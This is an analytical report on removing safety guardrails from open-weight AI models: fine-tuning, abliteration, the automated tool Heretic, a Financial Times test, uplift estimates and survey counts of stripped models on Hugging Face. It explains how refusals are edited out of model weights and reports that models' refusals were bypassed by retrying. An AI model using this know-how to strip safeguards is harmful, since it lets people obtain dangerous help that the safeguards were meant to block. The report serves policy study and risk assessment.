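# Automated tools for removing AI guardrails, and the skill it takes to modify a model

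## Open-weight models, their guardrails and what it takes to remove them

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer has published its weights, the numbers it learned in training, so that anyone can download, run, change and share it. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Meta and OpenAI have released models this way. These models usually come with guardrails, a trained tendency to refuse requests that look harmful. Researchers have known since at least 2023 that someone with the weights can remove the guardrails. This used to require a working knowledge of machine learning, but since late 2025 free software has automated most of the process. How much the software helps people who mean harm is an open question, and the answer depends largely on what they lacked before it was available.

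### What safety training puts in, and why it comes out

*Beyond the Binary* (2026), a policy report on when to release models openly, defines a model's weights as the numerical parameters that capture what it has learned. A large language model has billions of them. Each one sets how strongly one part of the network influences another, and together they determine what the model produces for a given input. Publishing the weights gives others nearly everything that makes the model useful. But developers tend to keep the training data and training code private, which is why Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, prefer "open-weight" to the looser "open source".

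Developers train a model to refuse harmful requests late in its development. During pre-training, the long and expensive first stage, the model learns most of its information from a vast quantity of text, including whatever the text contained about explosives or break-ins. A model at this stage does not consistently refuse requests. The developer then trains it further on sample conversations in which harmful requests are refused, and on human ratings of answers. Each round adjusts the weights slightly, until the model usually refuses requests that resemble the harmful samples. A May 2026 NPR story, which WXXI News ran as *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, describes the results as patchy. Some harmful requests still get through, and users complain that the models refuse harmless ones.

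This training mostly leaves the model's knowledge intact. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, point out that researchers find it hard to remove knowledge once a model has learned it. The habit of refusing is much easier to remove. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for graded access to powerful models, reviews the experiments and describes such safety behaviour as shallow and cheap to reverse for anyone with the weights.

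One way to remove a model's guardrails is fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a bit further on a small set of chosen examples. Developers use fine-tuning to teach a model to refuse some requests, and a law firm might use it to adapt a model to drafting contracts. A person who picks other examples can use it to train the refusals away.

Abliteration suppresses refusal by editing the model's weights directly, without further training, and leaves the rest of the model mostly unchanged.

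### Why the user of a hosted model normally can't do this

An ordinary user of ChatGPT or Claude has neither option, because those models are closed. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) defines a closed model as a system that accepts text through an interface, processes it by a hidden procedure and outputs more text. The user has no access to the weights. A cleverly worded prompt, called a jailbreak, may get the model to answer a request it would otherwise refuse, but it doesn't change the model, and the company can release a fix to everyone at once.

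The company can also filter the model's inputs and outputs, watch accounts for signs of misuse and ban the people behind them. These safeguards depend on control over access, as the UK government's AI Security Institute explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and a developer gives up that control when it releases the weights. Casper and colleagues still recommend shipping filters with open-weight models, but concede that a user who has the model can trivially switch them off.

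Some companies, however, let customers fine-tune a closed model through a paid service without seeing the weights, and researchers have used such a service to remove a model's protections. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* cites this result and adds that removing protections costs far less when the weights are public, and that nobody can then undo it. By contrast, when outside evaluators found an April 2025 update to the closed model GPT-4o excessively flattering and prone to encouraging self-harm, OpenAI went back to the old version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI open-weight model with over three million downloads a month, which the company cannot recall.

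### Four parts of the barrier

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the safeguards of open-weight models as "relatively easy to remove". How easy depends on at least four things: a person's knowledge, their computing power, their time, and their chance of finding a copy whose safeguards someone else has already removed. A tool can make one of these less of an obstacle and leave the others about the same.

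The knowledge needed to remove guardrails has probably fallen more than the other requirements. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told NPR in the WXXI News story that removal used to be a job for a senior data scientist at a leading lab, and that anyone with an internet connection and a $400 laptop can now do it. Schwartz's company sells safety testing to AI developers, so his claim deserves some skepticism. But it is hard to dispute that removal now takes less skill, because Heretic, a free program that automates abliteration, needs almost no input from its user.

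Removing a model's guardrails can be cheap, but running the model afterwards also takes computing power. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* reports that one research team undid the safety training of a 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 for under $200 of computing. A $400 laptop can run only a small model. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was among the strongest open-weight models of 2026, but @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, a Japanese summary of an analysis by the research firm RedMonk, treats it as too large to run locally in practice. People can rent bigger machines if they have the money, but the rental company might notice what they are doing.

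WXXI News reports that the automated process can take as little as a few minutes, presumably for a small model on decent hardware. Automation should also shorten the wait between a new model's release and the appearance of its first copy without guardrails, though that wait has little to do with how much work the removal takes.

People can also download a model whose guardrails someone else has already removed. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, lists thousands of them. Hosting sites can take models down, and Bengio and colleagues think this is a significant barrier for many casual malicious users. It is less of a barrier for motivated ones, who can look for a copy on another site or get one from someone who saved it.

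### The person who strips and the person who downloads

People who download a model with its guardrails already removed avoid most of the difficulty of removing them. The person who removes them needs hardware, time, and either knowledge or a tool that substitutes for it, but only has to do this once. Someone else may then repackage the model so that it runs easily on ordinary computers. After that, users only need to find the file online and have a computer that can run it.

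This makes talk of "lowering the skill barrier" rather ambiguous. Bengio and colleagues write that many users won't have the skill or the incentive to remove safeguards, and that highly motivated malicious actors are the concern. This seems right about the people who remove safeguards themselves. But a given model needs roughly one skilled person to do that, and then a user without the skill only has to find the modified version.

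A tool that lets a thousand more people remove guardrails may do very little for someone who wants a popular model, because stripped copies of it already exist. The same tool could matter a good deal for a model released yesterday, or for an obscure one that no hobbyist has modified. It would also matter if hosting sites began seriously removing stripped copies, since a person who can make a copy doesn't need to find one. Anyone estimating what automation has changed therefore has to specify whether they mean the barrier for people who make stripped copies or for people who only want to use one.

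### Uplift depends on the baseline

Uplift is how much more a person can achieve with a tool than with the best alternative already available to them, called the baseline. Bengio and colleagues define an uplift study as one that compares how people perform a task with an AI model and with a baseline, such as internet access without AI. For a stripped model, the baseline could be a search engine, the same model with its guardrails on, or an older stripped model already in circulation.

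In an invented example, a fraudster wants to write a hundred scam emails in a language he speaks badly. An email succeeds if a native speaker would think another native speaker wrote it. With a search engine and copied templates, he writes 20 that succeed. The unmodified model refuses plainly fraudulent requests, but many scam emails look like ordinary business letters, so he reaches 60 with its help. A stripped model from last year gets him to 70, and a newly stripped one gets him to 75.

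The new model's uplift is then 55 emails against the search engine, 15 against the unmodified model and 5 against last year's stripped one. All three figures are correct, but someone alarmed about open-weight models will quote the 55, and someone defending the latest release will quote the 5. The 15 is the relevant figure for judging whether guardrails do any good. The relevant figure for judging a new removal tool is whatever it adds to the stripped copies that people could already get, which might be 5 or nothing.

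The small figure can be misleading, though, because small increases can add up to a substantial one. Bengio and colleagues make this point about marginal risk, the risk that a release adds beyond what existing models and technologies already pose. If every release adds only five emails to the one before, nobody ever reports a large increase, but after some years the fraudster's total is much higher than when he started.

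Some open-weight models help with hacking even before anyone modifies them. When AISI tested recent open-weight models on hacking tasks, their safeguards were barely an obstacle. DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused, but a few repeat attempts got past the refusals. A joint British and American test of Kimi K3, which The Decoder covered in *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, likewise found that the model helped with offensive hacking without refusing. An attacker would gain almost nothing by removing the guardrails from such a model for hacking.

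### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

The original model's capabilities also limit what a stripped model can do. Abliteration removes refusals without adding knowledge. Fine-tuning can add harmful capabilities, as Casper and colleagues note, but it still starts from the model the developer built. This is why the gap between the best open-weight models and the best closed ones matters.

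Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimates that open-weight models lagged the leading models by four months on average between January and late May 2026. For each day in that period, its researchers took the open-weight model with the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single scale built from many benchmarks, and looked for the most recent date on which the leading model of the time was not significantly better. The test is lenient because an open-weight model counts as having caught up if it scores higher in at least 5% of resampled versions of the data. If the best estimate of its score has to be higher, the gap becomes six months.

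Even six may be too low. Epoch AI warns that closed labs don't always release their best models, and that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, plausibly because their developers tune harder for the public ones. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared the two kinds of benchmark and concluded that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also notes that outside hosting services may run open-weight models badly, which would make the gap look larger than it is.

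In July 2026 AISI reported a separate lag for hacking of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025, after testing two Chinese models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. On 70 short tasks, graded from novice to expert, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which came out four months earlier. AISI also has models attack simulated company networks from start to finish. In one such attack, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which is nearly seven months older. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has few networks to test on, and they lack the active defenders of a well-protected real network.

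A lag measured in months can also hide a large difference in ability. CAISI, the American counterpart of AISI, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model on cyber tasks at its release, but that it was still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. AISI's lag figure and CAISI's judgment can both be right, because only two months earlier two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had ever observed. AISI says its figure doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat those jumps.

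Later measurements fall in the same general range. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026) gives that figure for GLM-5.3, the successor to the model AISI tested. For general ability, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that the best open-weight model on 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind closed models. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. These figures depend on the day chosen. Kimi's lag was 64 days when its weights came out in November, and it grew while no stronger open-weight model appeared. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggests that the gap for Chinese models could widen to nine months, as the United States restricts their developers' access to rented chips and closed labs make it harder to train on the outputs of their models.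 Nobody has yet measured a gap that large on these indices in 2026.

These figures all describe the largest open-weight models, which most people who download a stripped model will never run at home. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year. A fuller version of the text, copied on Longterm Wiki, puts the lag at 6 to 12 months for a single gaming card costing under $2,500. It adds that the lag in real use may be somewhat longer, because developers are more likely to optimise small models for particular benchmarks.

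## Heretic and the automation of guardrail removal

Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, a German mathematician and software developer, released Heretic in November 2025. Within a year it had become the most widely used tool for abliteration, according to *Heretic-Entwickler Philipp Emanuel Weidmann ist tot*, HeadTopics' summary of a report by the publisher heise on his death in November 2026.

The technique was already public. In June 2024, t3n's German article *Abliteration* reported that an AI specialist had published a full walkthrough online, including code. But t3n called the procedure quite complex and suggested it only to readers who felt technically confident. For about a year and a half, removal was free and publicly documented, but most people still couldn't do it.

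### What a specialist used to do

Before Heretic, removing a model's guardrails took a working knowledge of its internals, according to *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (Garcia, May, McKenzie and colleagues, 2026), a 10a Labs survey of the people who make and share such models. The person had to understand the network well enough to work out what in it was associated with refusing, and to prepare some requests that the model refused and some that it answered. They then had to choose what to change in the weights and how strongly, because too weak an edit leaves the refusals in place and too strong a one can make the model ramble. Finally, they had to check for damage and, if they found any, choose again.

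Heretic automates the first three jobs and part of the fourth. It searches for a change that reduces the model's refusals while altering its ordinary answers little. Weidmann published it under the username p-e-w, and he writes in the documentation, p-e-w's *Heretic*, that users don't need to understand a model's internals as long as they can run a command-line program, which they start by typing instead of clicking. Many office workers have never done this, and getting the supporting software to work with a graphics card can take an evening. But a beginner can learn to do both fairly quickly, with almost no knowledge of AI.

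Weidmann tested a Google model whose guardrails Heretic had removed without human help. It refused 3 of 100 harmful requests, the same number as each of two versions that people had modified by hand, and its ordinary answers had changed less than theirs. Weidmann chose the model and did the measuring himself, so the results may overstate how well Heretic works. But if they are roughly right, a beginner using Heretic gets a model about as good as what a skilled person used to make.

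Heretic only partly automates the check for damage. It can measure how far the model's ordinary answers have shifted, but Weidmann himself warns that automatic measurements are no substitute for human evaluation. Someone still has to use the model for a while to see whether it has become worse at tasks such as arithmetic or following instructions. A user who knows no chemistry won't notice when a model without guardrails gets chemistry wrong. The model may well have been wrong before its guardrails were removed, but nobody could tell while it was refusing to answer.

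### Removal was cheap before it was easy

In 2023, Qi and colleagues removed the guardrails of a closed OpenAI model through the company's own fine-tuning service, using ten examples and spending a trivial sum (*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*). The same year, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish removed the guardrails of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model for under $200 with a single graphics card (*LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*).

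Money and hardware seem to have mostly stopped being serious obstacles by 2023, so the main obstacle Heretic removed two years later was probably the need for knowledge. The two results don't quite establish this, however. Qi and colleagues didn't need their own hardware because the training ran on OpenAI's machines, and the $200 covers only computing. Labour may well have been the larger expense. If a specialist charging $100 an hour had spent two working days on the Llama 2 job, the labour would have cost $1,600, eight times the computing bill.

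It is less clear how rare such people were. Schwartz of Alice spoke of a senior data scientist at a leading lab, but Garcia and colleagues count roughly 640 accounts that had published stripped models before Heretic came out, and it's hard to believe that senior lab employees ran most of them. Hobbyists who had learned from walkthroughs like the one t3n covered presumably ran many. Heretic did replace real knowledge, but probably knowledge that a keen amateur could acquire in some weeks, much less than Schwartz's description suggests.

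Heretic also helps people who already know how to modify a model. Garcia and colleagues found one account that had used it on models from 72 different families in 79 days, or nearly one a day. Whoever runs the account might have been able to do the same work by hand, but hardly that fast. Automation saves such a user hours of trial and error. The benefit then goes mostly to downloaders, who get stripped copies of more models, sooner.

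So automation saved beginners the learning and experts the time. It saved neither of them much money, because there wasn't much left to save.

WXXI News, citing Alice's research, reports that a cybercrime forum user who wanted to use AI for scam calls asked how to get around a model's guardrails, and another user recommended Heretic. The first user evidently didn't know how to do it, and the tool was suggested as a substitute for that knowledge. It is unknown whether the first user ever ran Heretic or made a successful scam call.

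### The Financial Times test

In May 2026 the Financial Times published the best-known demonstration of Heretic. The newspaper used the tool to strip the guardrails from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes, "without any specialist hardware". The original model had refused to answer a question about the lethal dose of a poison, but the stripped model answered it. In wider tests that the newspaper did with Alice, stripped models responded to prompts about biological weapons, malware and child exploitation. The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* carries the full report.

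This is fairly good evidence that removing guardrails now takes less skill. The journalists had an AI security company as a partner, so they weren't quite average people, but they were closer to average than the specialists who did this work in 2023. Kawin Ethayarajh, who teaches applied AI at the University of Chicago's business school, similarly told the reporters that removal once took a more informed and persistent person and is now much easier for the average one.

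The hardware is harder to explain. Meta released Llama 3.3 at 70 billion parameters, but the newspaper didn't report the size of the model whose guardrails it removed or the machine it used. At the usual two bytes per parameter, 70 billion parameters take up 140 gigabytes of memory, while a top gaming card has 24 or 32. Compressing the model to a quarter of its size would reduce it to 35 gigabytes, which is still slightly too much for one card.

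The speed is also hard to explain. In March 2026 p-e-w said Heretic takes about 45 minutes to process an 8-billion-parameter model on one consumer graphics card. If the time grows in proportion to model size, a 70-billion-parameter model would take about six and a half hours, even if it fit in the card's memory. The newspaper's machine would have had to be roughly 40 times as fast to finish in ten minutes.

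Several explanations could reconcile these figures. The testers may have rented a powerful server by the hour and not counted it as specialist hardware, since anyone with a credit card can rent one. They may have used a smaller model derived from Llama 3.3, or run a shorter search and accepted a rougher result. Heretic may also have become faster between March and May.

This barely affects the claim about skill, because the user does about the same amount of work in each case. But the Llama 3.3 test can't support Schwartz's claim about the $400 laptop for a large model unless the newspaper says what machine it used.

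The newspaper showed that stripped models comply with dangerous prompts, but its test provides very little evidence about uplift, the help a model gives beyond what other sources offer. The newspaper didn't report how accurate the answers were or compare them with what the same person could have found elsewhere. Toxicology references print lethal doses, for example, so a model that supplies one gives roughly the same help as a library.

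Alice has a commercial interest in alarming results, which is a reason for someone else to repeat the wider tests, especially as the company went to the newspaper without first notifying Meta, Google or GitHub, the code-sharing site that hosts Heretic. That interest casts less doubt on the Llama 3.3 result, which the newspaper reported as its own work.

Weidmann also told the reporters that people had made more than 3,500 stripped models with Heretic, and that these had been downloaded 13 million times. He later put the total at over 100 million downloads from Hugging Face alone, HeadTopics reports. These are a developer's claims about his own software, and even if they are accurate, they don't show how many people use the models. One person may download a dozen models and keep none of them, and an automated system may download the same file every time it restarts.

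He also said that he had removed the guardrails from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. If that is true, an unguarded version became available almost as soon as the guarded one did. But he knew the tool better than anyone else, so his speed is little evidence of what a beginner could do with a model that nobody had tried to modify before.

### What still limits the tool

Abliteration usually reduces the model's quality somewhat. Heretic limits the damage but does not eliminate it, and even in Weidmann's favourable example the modified model's ordinary answers had measurably changed. The average change can also be small even when one skill has changed a lot.

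People who use these tools also disagree about how to measure success. *Heretic and the new reality of modifiable AI safety* (2026), a blog post on what the tool means for businesses, describes their discussions about the limits of simply counting refusals. A program that looks for the typical wording of a refusal can count a reply as a refusal when it opens with a warning and then answers in full. The reverse error, counting a vague or useless reply as a success because it avoids that wording, seems at least as important for estimating harm.

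Hardware is the firmer limit. Garcia and colleagues found that 41% of the entries in their survey had between 3 and 8 billion parameters, the range that runs most easily on laptops and consumer graphics cards. At two bytes per parameter, an 8-billion-parameter model takes up 16 gigabytes, which fits on a good gaming card. A trillion-parameter model would take up 2,000 gigabytes, and even compressed to a quarter of that size it would need a rack of professional cards. Automation hardly helps, because the tool has to load the model to modify it and the user has to load it again to use it.

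The Llama 2 result shows that renting hardware for a 70-billion-parameter model was already affordable in 2023, so hardware mostly limits people who insist on doing everything at home, who may include those with the most to hide. Renting costs more for the very largest models. Removing the guardrails is a one-off cost, but the person has to keep paying for rented hardware for as long as they use the model.

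Heretic doesn't work on every model. In March 2026 it supported most common designs but not some of the newer ones, so a beginner might not be able to modify a model with an unusual architecture until someone extended the tool. It is now uncertain who will do that. DonanımHaber's *Yapay zekâ araçlarındaki sansürü kaldıran Heretic'in geliştiricisi evinde ölü bulundu* reports that Weidmann archived the project in late November 2026, named no successor and left it to the community to decide how to continue. The licence allows anyone to modify and share the code, and more than 43,000 GitHub users had starred (bookmarked) the project, so someone will probably continue it. If nobody does, the tool will still work on the models it already supports but will slowly become less useful for new ones.

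People can also get around these limits by paying someone else. heise online's *Abliteration AI verdient Geld mit enthemmten KI-Modellen* (2026) covers Abliteration AI, a start-up whose business is removing refusals. A paid service could spare its customers all of the technical work. But the company also knows something about who its customers are, a drawback for criminals that they would avoid by using free software.

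### Weidmann's case for unrestricted models

Weidmann regarded what he was removing as censorship. His documentation uses that word and puts "safety alignment" in quotation marks. In the interview that WXXI News ran, he compared an AI model to a search engine, a system for processing and retrieving information that people can use in many ways. He saw criminal use of AI models as a consequence of their being tools.

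He mainly objected to the people who set the limits. He said that a "very small set of entities", meaning the big AI companies, decides what is acceptable, and that this creates a stifling intellectual climate he did not want to work in. He also feared that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, the existing power structure will become permanent, so he was working to keep Heretic available even if sites like Hugging Face took stripped models down.

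He took the argument further in his last post, from November 2026. According to DonanımHaber's summary, he expected AI to become the lens through which people see the world, and no longer just a work tool. Control over the models one uses would then be a matter of freedom of thought.

The comparison with a search engine is probably the weakest part of this. A search engine mostly points to pages other people wrote, while a model can write the code or the letter itself and revise it when the user complains. A model can also encourage the user, which a list of search results doesn't do. Samuel Hunter, a senior scientist at NCITE, a counterterrorism research consortium in Nebraska, was more worried by this encouragement than by the information. He had seen models stripped of their guardrails respond to a bomb plot with bubbly enthusiasm, and he feared what this could do to somebody with no other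 social connections.

Weidmann's point about who decides is harder to dismiss. Refusals reflect a company's judgment about what people should be able to ask, and most of those people had no say in it. The objection is persuasive when a model declines to discuss a political dispute or write a violent novel, but much less so when it declines to explain how to make a nerve agent, where it's difficult to see how refusing harms freedom of thought. Heretic suppresses refusals in general, so someone who only wants help with a violent novel gets a model that is also willing to talk about making a nerve agent.

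The argument about power also depends on refusals being what keeps ordinary people from the benefits of AI, which seems doubtful at the moment. An unmodified model will help with nearly everything most people want to do, while one with its refusals removed still trails the best closed models and needs expensive hardware if it is large. Weidmann could reply that he was thinking about later models, and that people who give up the ability to modify their software rarely get it back. That worry is reasonable, but it supports a right to modify models more clearly than it supports removing every refusal from today's models.

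### Legitimate uses and the companies' replies

Even people who worry about stripped models see good uses for them. Schwartz mentioned cybersecurity research and catching bad actors. Hunter said law enforcement might use a modified model to simulate possible terrorist attacks. heise online says Abliteration AI's product helps security teams but warns that it creates new risks of misuse. A defender who wants to know what an attacker could get out of a stripped model more or less has to try one, as Alice and the Financial Times did.

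Heretic also has uses unrelated to danger. It includes features for researchers who study how models represent information internally. Version 2.0, which Weidmann released in November 2026, can make a model less repetitive and less likely to flatter.

Defenders may not benefit from automation as much as beginners do. A police force or security firm can hire someone who knows how to remove a model's guardrails, or negotiate access to a less restricted model. A small charity that monitors extremist forums probably can't do either, so a free tool is more useful to it. The benefit also depends on the model. If a model's safeguards barely hinder hacking requests, as with DeepSeek V4-Pro, removing them gives defenders and beginners alike almost nothing.

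GitHub made a version of the defenders' argument when the Financial Times asked about Heretic. It said it prohibits content that directly supports unlawful attacks but allows source code that people could use to develop malware, because such code has educational value and is a net benefit to security. The policy is about malware, and GitHub did not explain whether the benefits also outweigh the harms for a tool whose main users may be hobbyists.

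Google called abliteration "a known technical challenge facing all open models" and said that its own open models go through rigorous safety evaluations before launch. In saying this, Google more or less concedes that people will remove the guardrails. The evaluations are reassuring only if they cover what the model can do without its guardrails, because a high refusal rate at launch is no evidence of how the modified copy that Weidmann had ready 90 minutes later behaves.

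Meta declined to comment, but a person close to the company said that it assesses the capabilities of its open models before release and holds back any it considers a catastrophic risk unless it finds sufficient mitigations. A developer can also leave dangerous material out of the training data, as OpenAI did for its gpt-oss models. Ethayarajh doubted that this would make a model well behaved, and thought it might leave the model too naive to recognise malicious use.

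Businesses that build products on open-weight models have a simpler problem. *Heretic and the new reality of modifiable AI safety* argues that they shouldn't rely on a model's refusals as a security boundary. It recommends that they instead control who can use the system and what data it can reach, monitor its use, and filter its output. This is sensible advice for a company running its own service, but it doesn't protect against somebody who runs a model with its guardrails removed at home.

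## Stripped models on Hugging Face before and after Heretic

People published more stripped models on Hugging Face after Heretic's release in November 2025, as would be expected if it made guardrail removal much easier. *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, the survey that 10a Labs published in September 2026, reports that producers, the people who strip models, uploaded about 89 new ones a month in the 22 months before Heretic and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after it. Heretic probably caused a good part of the rise, but other things were changing at the same time, and upload counts are weak evidence of how many people use stripped models or what they use them for.

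### How 10a Labs counted

Garcia and colleagues searched Hugging Face for 55 terms that tend to mark a stripped model, some of them in Chinese and Japanese, and checked everything uploaded by 15 known prolific producers. They found 17,727 candidate repositories (each the page and folder for one upload), dating from January 2024 to early March 2026. They used a language model, GPT-5, to sort the candidates, and it classed about 30% as false hits. The remaining 12,360 included 3,471 originals, or newly stripped models, and 8,164 copies compressed and repackaged to run on ordinary computers. The rest were blends of several models, and datasets for training refusals away.

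No person checked how GPT-5 sorted the repositories, and the researchers didn't estimate its error rate. They could have done so by having one person label a few hundred repositories by hand, which takes a day or two.

A steady error rate would inflate the counts for both periods alike and leave the comparison between them mostly intact. Errors that differ between the periods are a bigger problem, and there are some reasons to expect them. The researchers dated each repository by its upload but could only count those still online, so they missed any model uploaded in 2024 and later deleted. This makes the early months look emptier than they were. Models made with Heretic may also be easier to find, if their makers tend to put the tool's name in the title, whereas a hobbyist who stripped a model by hand in 2024 could have called it anything. Both errors would exaggerate Heretic's effect, though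 it's hard to believe they produced a nearly fourfold rise by themselves.

### How much of the rise was Heretic's

The timing fits Heretic well. Garcia and colleagues found no models made with it in October 2025 and 132 in November, or 55.5% of that month's originals. Heretic's share was 54% in the first quarter of 2026.

If Heretic's share was 54% for the whole period after its release, it accounted for about 183 of the 338 monthly originals, and other methods accounted for the remaining 155. Before the release, all methods together produced only 89 a month, so the output of other methods also rose, by 66 models a month. Heretic therefore accounted for about 183 of the total increase of 249 models a month, or a bit under three-quarters.

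Output may already have been growing, which could explain the other 66. The figure of 89 is an average over 22 months, so it doesn't show whether output rose during that time. If producers had made 20 models in January 2024 and steadily more each month until they reached 158 in October 2025, the average would still be 89, but the later 338 would be only about twice the October figure.

*Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) tracked stripped models on Hugging Face up to the end of August 2025. It found that new ones appeared faster and faster for most of that time, especially in the second half of 2024, but that growth had recently slowed. The existing trend therefore probably explains part of the rise, but it can't easily explain a jump in November, because it was already flattening in August.

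New base models, which people use as starting points, are another possible cause. Sokhansanj noticed that jumps in his data tended to follow major open-weight releases, and he attributed the 2025 slowdown to a shortage of notable new models. If developers released several popular models over the following winter, hobbyists would have stripped them with whatever tools they had. The November figures fit this explanation quite well. If 132 models were 55.5% of the month's output, the total was about 238, which leaves 106 for other methods, not far above the old average. To match the overall figures, the other methods must have averaged nearly 170 a month after that. Their output seems to have risen over the winter, possibly because there were new models to strip or because Heretic had drawn attention to the hobby.

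Much of the apparent growth in other methods may also be due to unidentified use of Heretic. Over the whole survey, the researchers found no sign of how 21% of the originals were made, and they could tell that another 17% were abliterated but not with which tool. If those shares held after November, about 128 originals a month had no identifiable tool. If Heretic made roughly half of those, the other methods would be back at 89 a month, and Heretic would account for the whole rise.

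A larger uncertainty is how many of Heretic's users already stripped models and just switched tools. Someone who used to strip two models a month by hand, and now strips the same two with Heretic, adds two to Heretic's count and nothing to the supply. If a third of Heretic's 183 monthly models came from switching, producers would have made about 216 models a month without Heretic, and it added 122. If two-thirds did, they would have made 277, and Heretic added only 61. Depending on the amount of switching, Heretic may have done anything from raising output by about a fifth to slightly more than doubling it. Even the top of that range is well short of the near-quadrupling in the raw before-and-after figures.

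### New producers and repeat producers

The number of producers could help to settle this, because new producers can't have switched from another tool. By the survey's count, the total rose from roughly 640 before Heretic to over 1,055. But this total is cumulative and includes accounts that uploaded one model and then stopped, so it could only go up. The rate of new producers is more informative, and it rose from about 29 a month before Heretic to about 92 a month after.

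Garcia and colleagues credit Heretic with this expansion, but their own figures make that doubtful. Heretic's users published an average of 4.6 models each. If Heretic was used for 54% of the roughly 1,520 originals of the later period, or about 820 models, those came from around 180 accounts. There were 415 new producers, so even if all of Heretic's users were new, more than half of the newcomers used something else or left no sign of using Heretic.

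Heretic's users were more likely to publish more than one model, though. Of these users, 48.7% published only one, compared with 69 to 75% of those who used fine-tuning, even though the fine-tuners had up to two years to publish a second and Heretic's users had a few months at most. This is probably because making a second model with Heretic takes almost no extra work. Being a repeat producer therefore takes less commitment than it used to, since someone who leaves a computer running overnight and publishes three sizes of the same model counts as one.

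The survey also misses the people who matter most for the question of skill, beginners who strip a model to do something illegal with it. It counts only what people publish, and these beginners have no reason to share their models and some reason not to. A thousand more hobbyists on Hugging Face would suggest that removal has become easy, but the number of people doing it with bad intentions would still be unknown.

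### Other counts, and why they differ

Stripped models were already plentiful before Heretic. Sokhansanj counted 8,608 repositories of them as of 9 September 2025, two months before Heretic's release. That was less than half a percent of the more than two million models on Hugging Face. People had downloaded the stripped models at least 43.1 million times, while a single ordinary model from Alibaba had 38.4 million downloads by the same date. The true number of repositories may be a little lower, because his search terms included "roleplay", which would pick up some models that people built for fiction without deliberately removing guardrails.

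Sokhansanj also tested whether stripped models work as labeled. He gave 50 unsafe requests, on subjects such as fraud and election disinformation, to 20 stripped models and five unmodified ones. The stripped models complied with 80.0% of the requests on average, and the unmodified ones with 19.2%. (Garcia and colleagues quote 74.1% for the stripped models, from an earlier version of the paper, before peer review.) Sokhansanj used GPT-5 to grade the answers and, unlike 10a Labs, checked its grading, which matched his own on 99.3% of a sample of 300.

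The gap between 80% and 19% is too large to be an accident of the sample. The exact figures are less reliable because the sample had only 20 models and favoured large, recent ones. He also based some of the requests on European or Chinese rules, so readers elsewhere might find a few of them fairly harmless. The test measured only whether the models complied, not how good their answers were.

In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) found a larger number, 11,598 models, by tracing how models were derived rather than relying on their names. They started with datasets of known content and about 1,200 models they knew lacked safeguards, then mapped how 17,104 models on Hugging Face derived from one another and from those datasets. A program used this map to infer which other models lacked safeguards. For example, a model made by training an unguarded one on a toxic dataset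 is almost certainly unguarded, whatever its page says. The researchers tested 84 of the models they had found, and none had safeguards.

That's a better check than 10a Labs made, but it confirms only that a model lacks safeguards, not that someone removed them. Lin and colleagues therefore include models that never had any. The most popular entry on their list, with over 19 million downloads, is Mistral-7B-v0.1, a base model straight from pre-training. Students, companies and researchers download such models to build all sorts of things, such as a translation tool for Icelandic. Those downloads are therefore almost no guide to the demand for models without guardrails, and any total that includes them greatly overstates it.

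In May 2026 WXXI News reported that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 abliterated models, up from about 600 in 2024. It also cited research by NCITE, the counterterrorism consortium, which found that abliterated models now outnumber those whose guardrails people removed in other ways. The tenfold growth is probably real, but some of it must reflect people switching from fine-tuning, since the figure covers only abliteration, which was new in 2024. The figure also seems to be a count of listings, which would include repackaged copies.

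Sokhansanj counted 8,608 stripped models in September 2025, and 10a Labs found 12,360 six months later. The two counts are compatible, but the increase of more than 40% isn't a reliable measure of growth, because most of it could come from different search terms.

At an NCITE workshop in April 2026, members of Congress typed violent scenarios into stripped models and got detailed answers (NCITE, 2026). Andrew Ogles, who chairs a House subcommittee on cybersecurity, was struck that most of the tools were "readily off-the-shelf and easy to access", and the counts support him. The researchers had chosen and brought the models, so the workshop showed that stripped models are available and will answer violent prompts, but not how many other people use them that way.

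### What people build with them

Usage is hard to observe because people run these models on their own computers, where neither the developer nor Hugging Face can see it. Download counts are a poor substitute because Hugging Face doesn't publish them per user.

Garcia and colleagues looked instead for applications that people had built around a stripped model and posted on GitHub, and found 1,643. More than a third were general chatbots, 16% were cybersecurity tools, and another 16% were document-processing programs. An application is better evidence of use than an upload, because somebody had a purpose in mind and did some work towards it.

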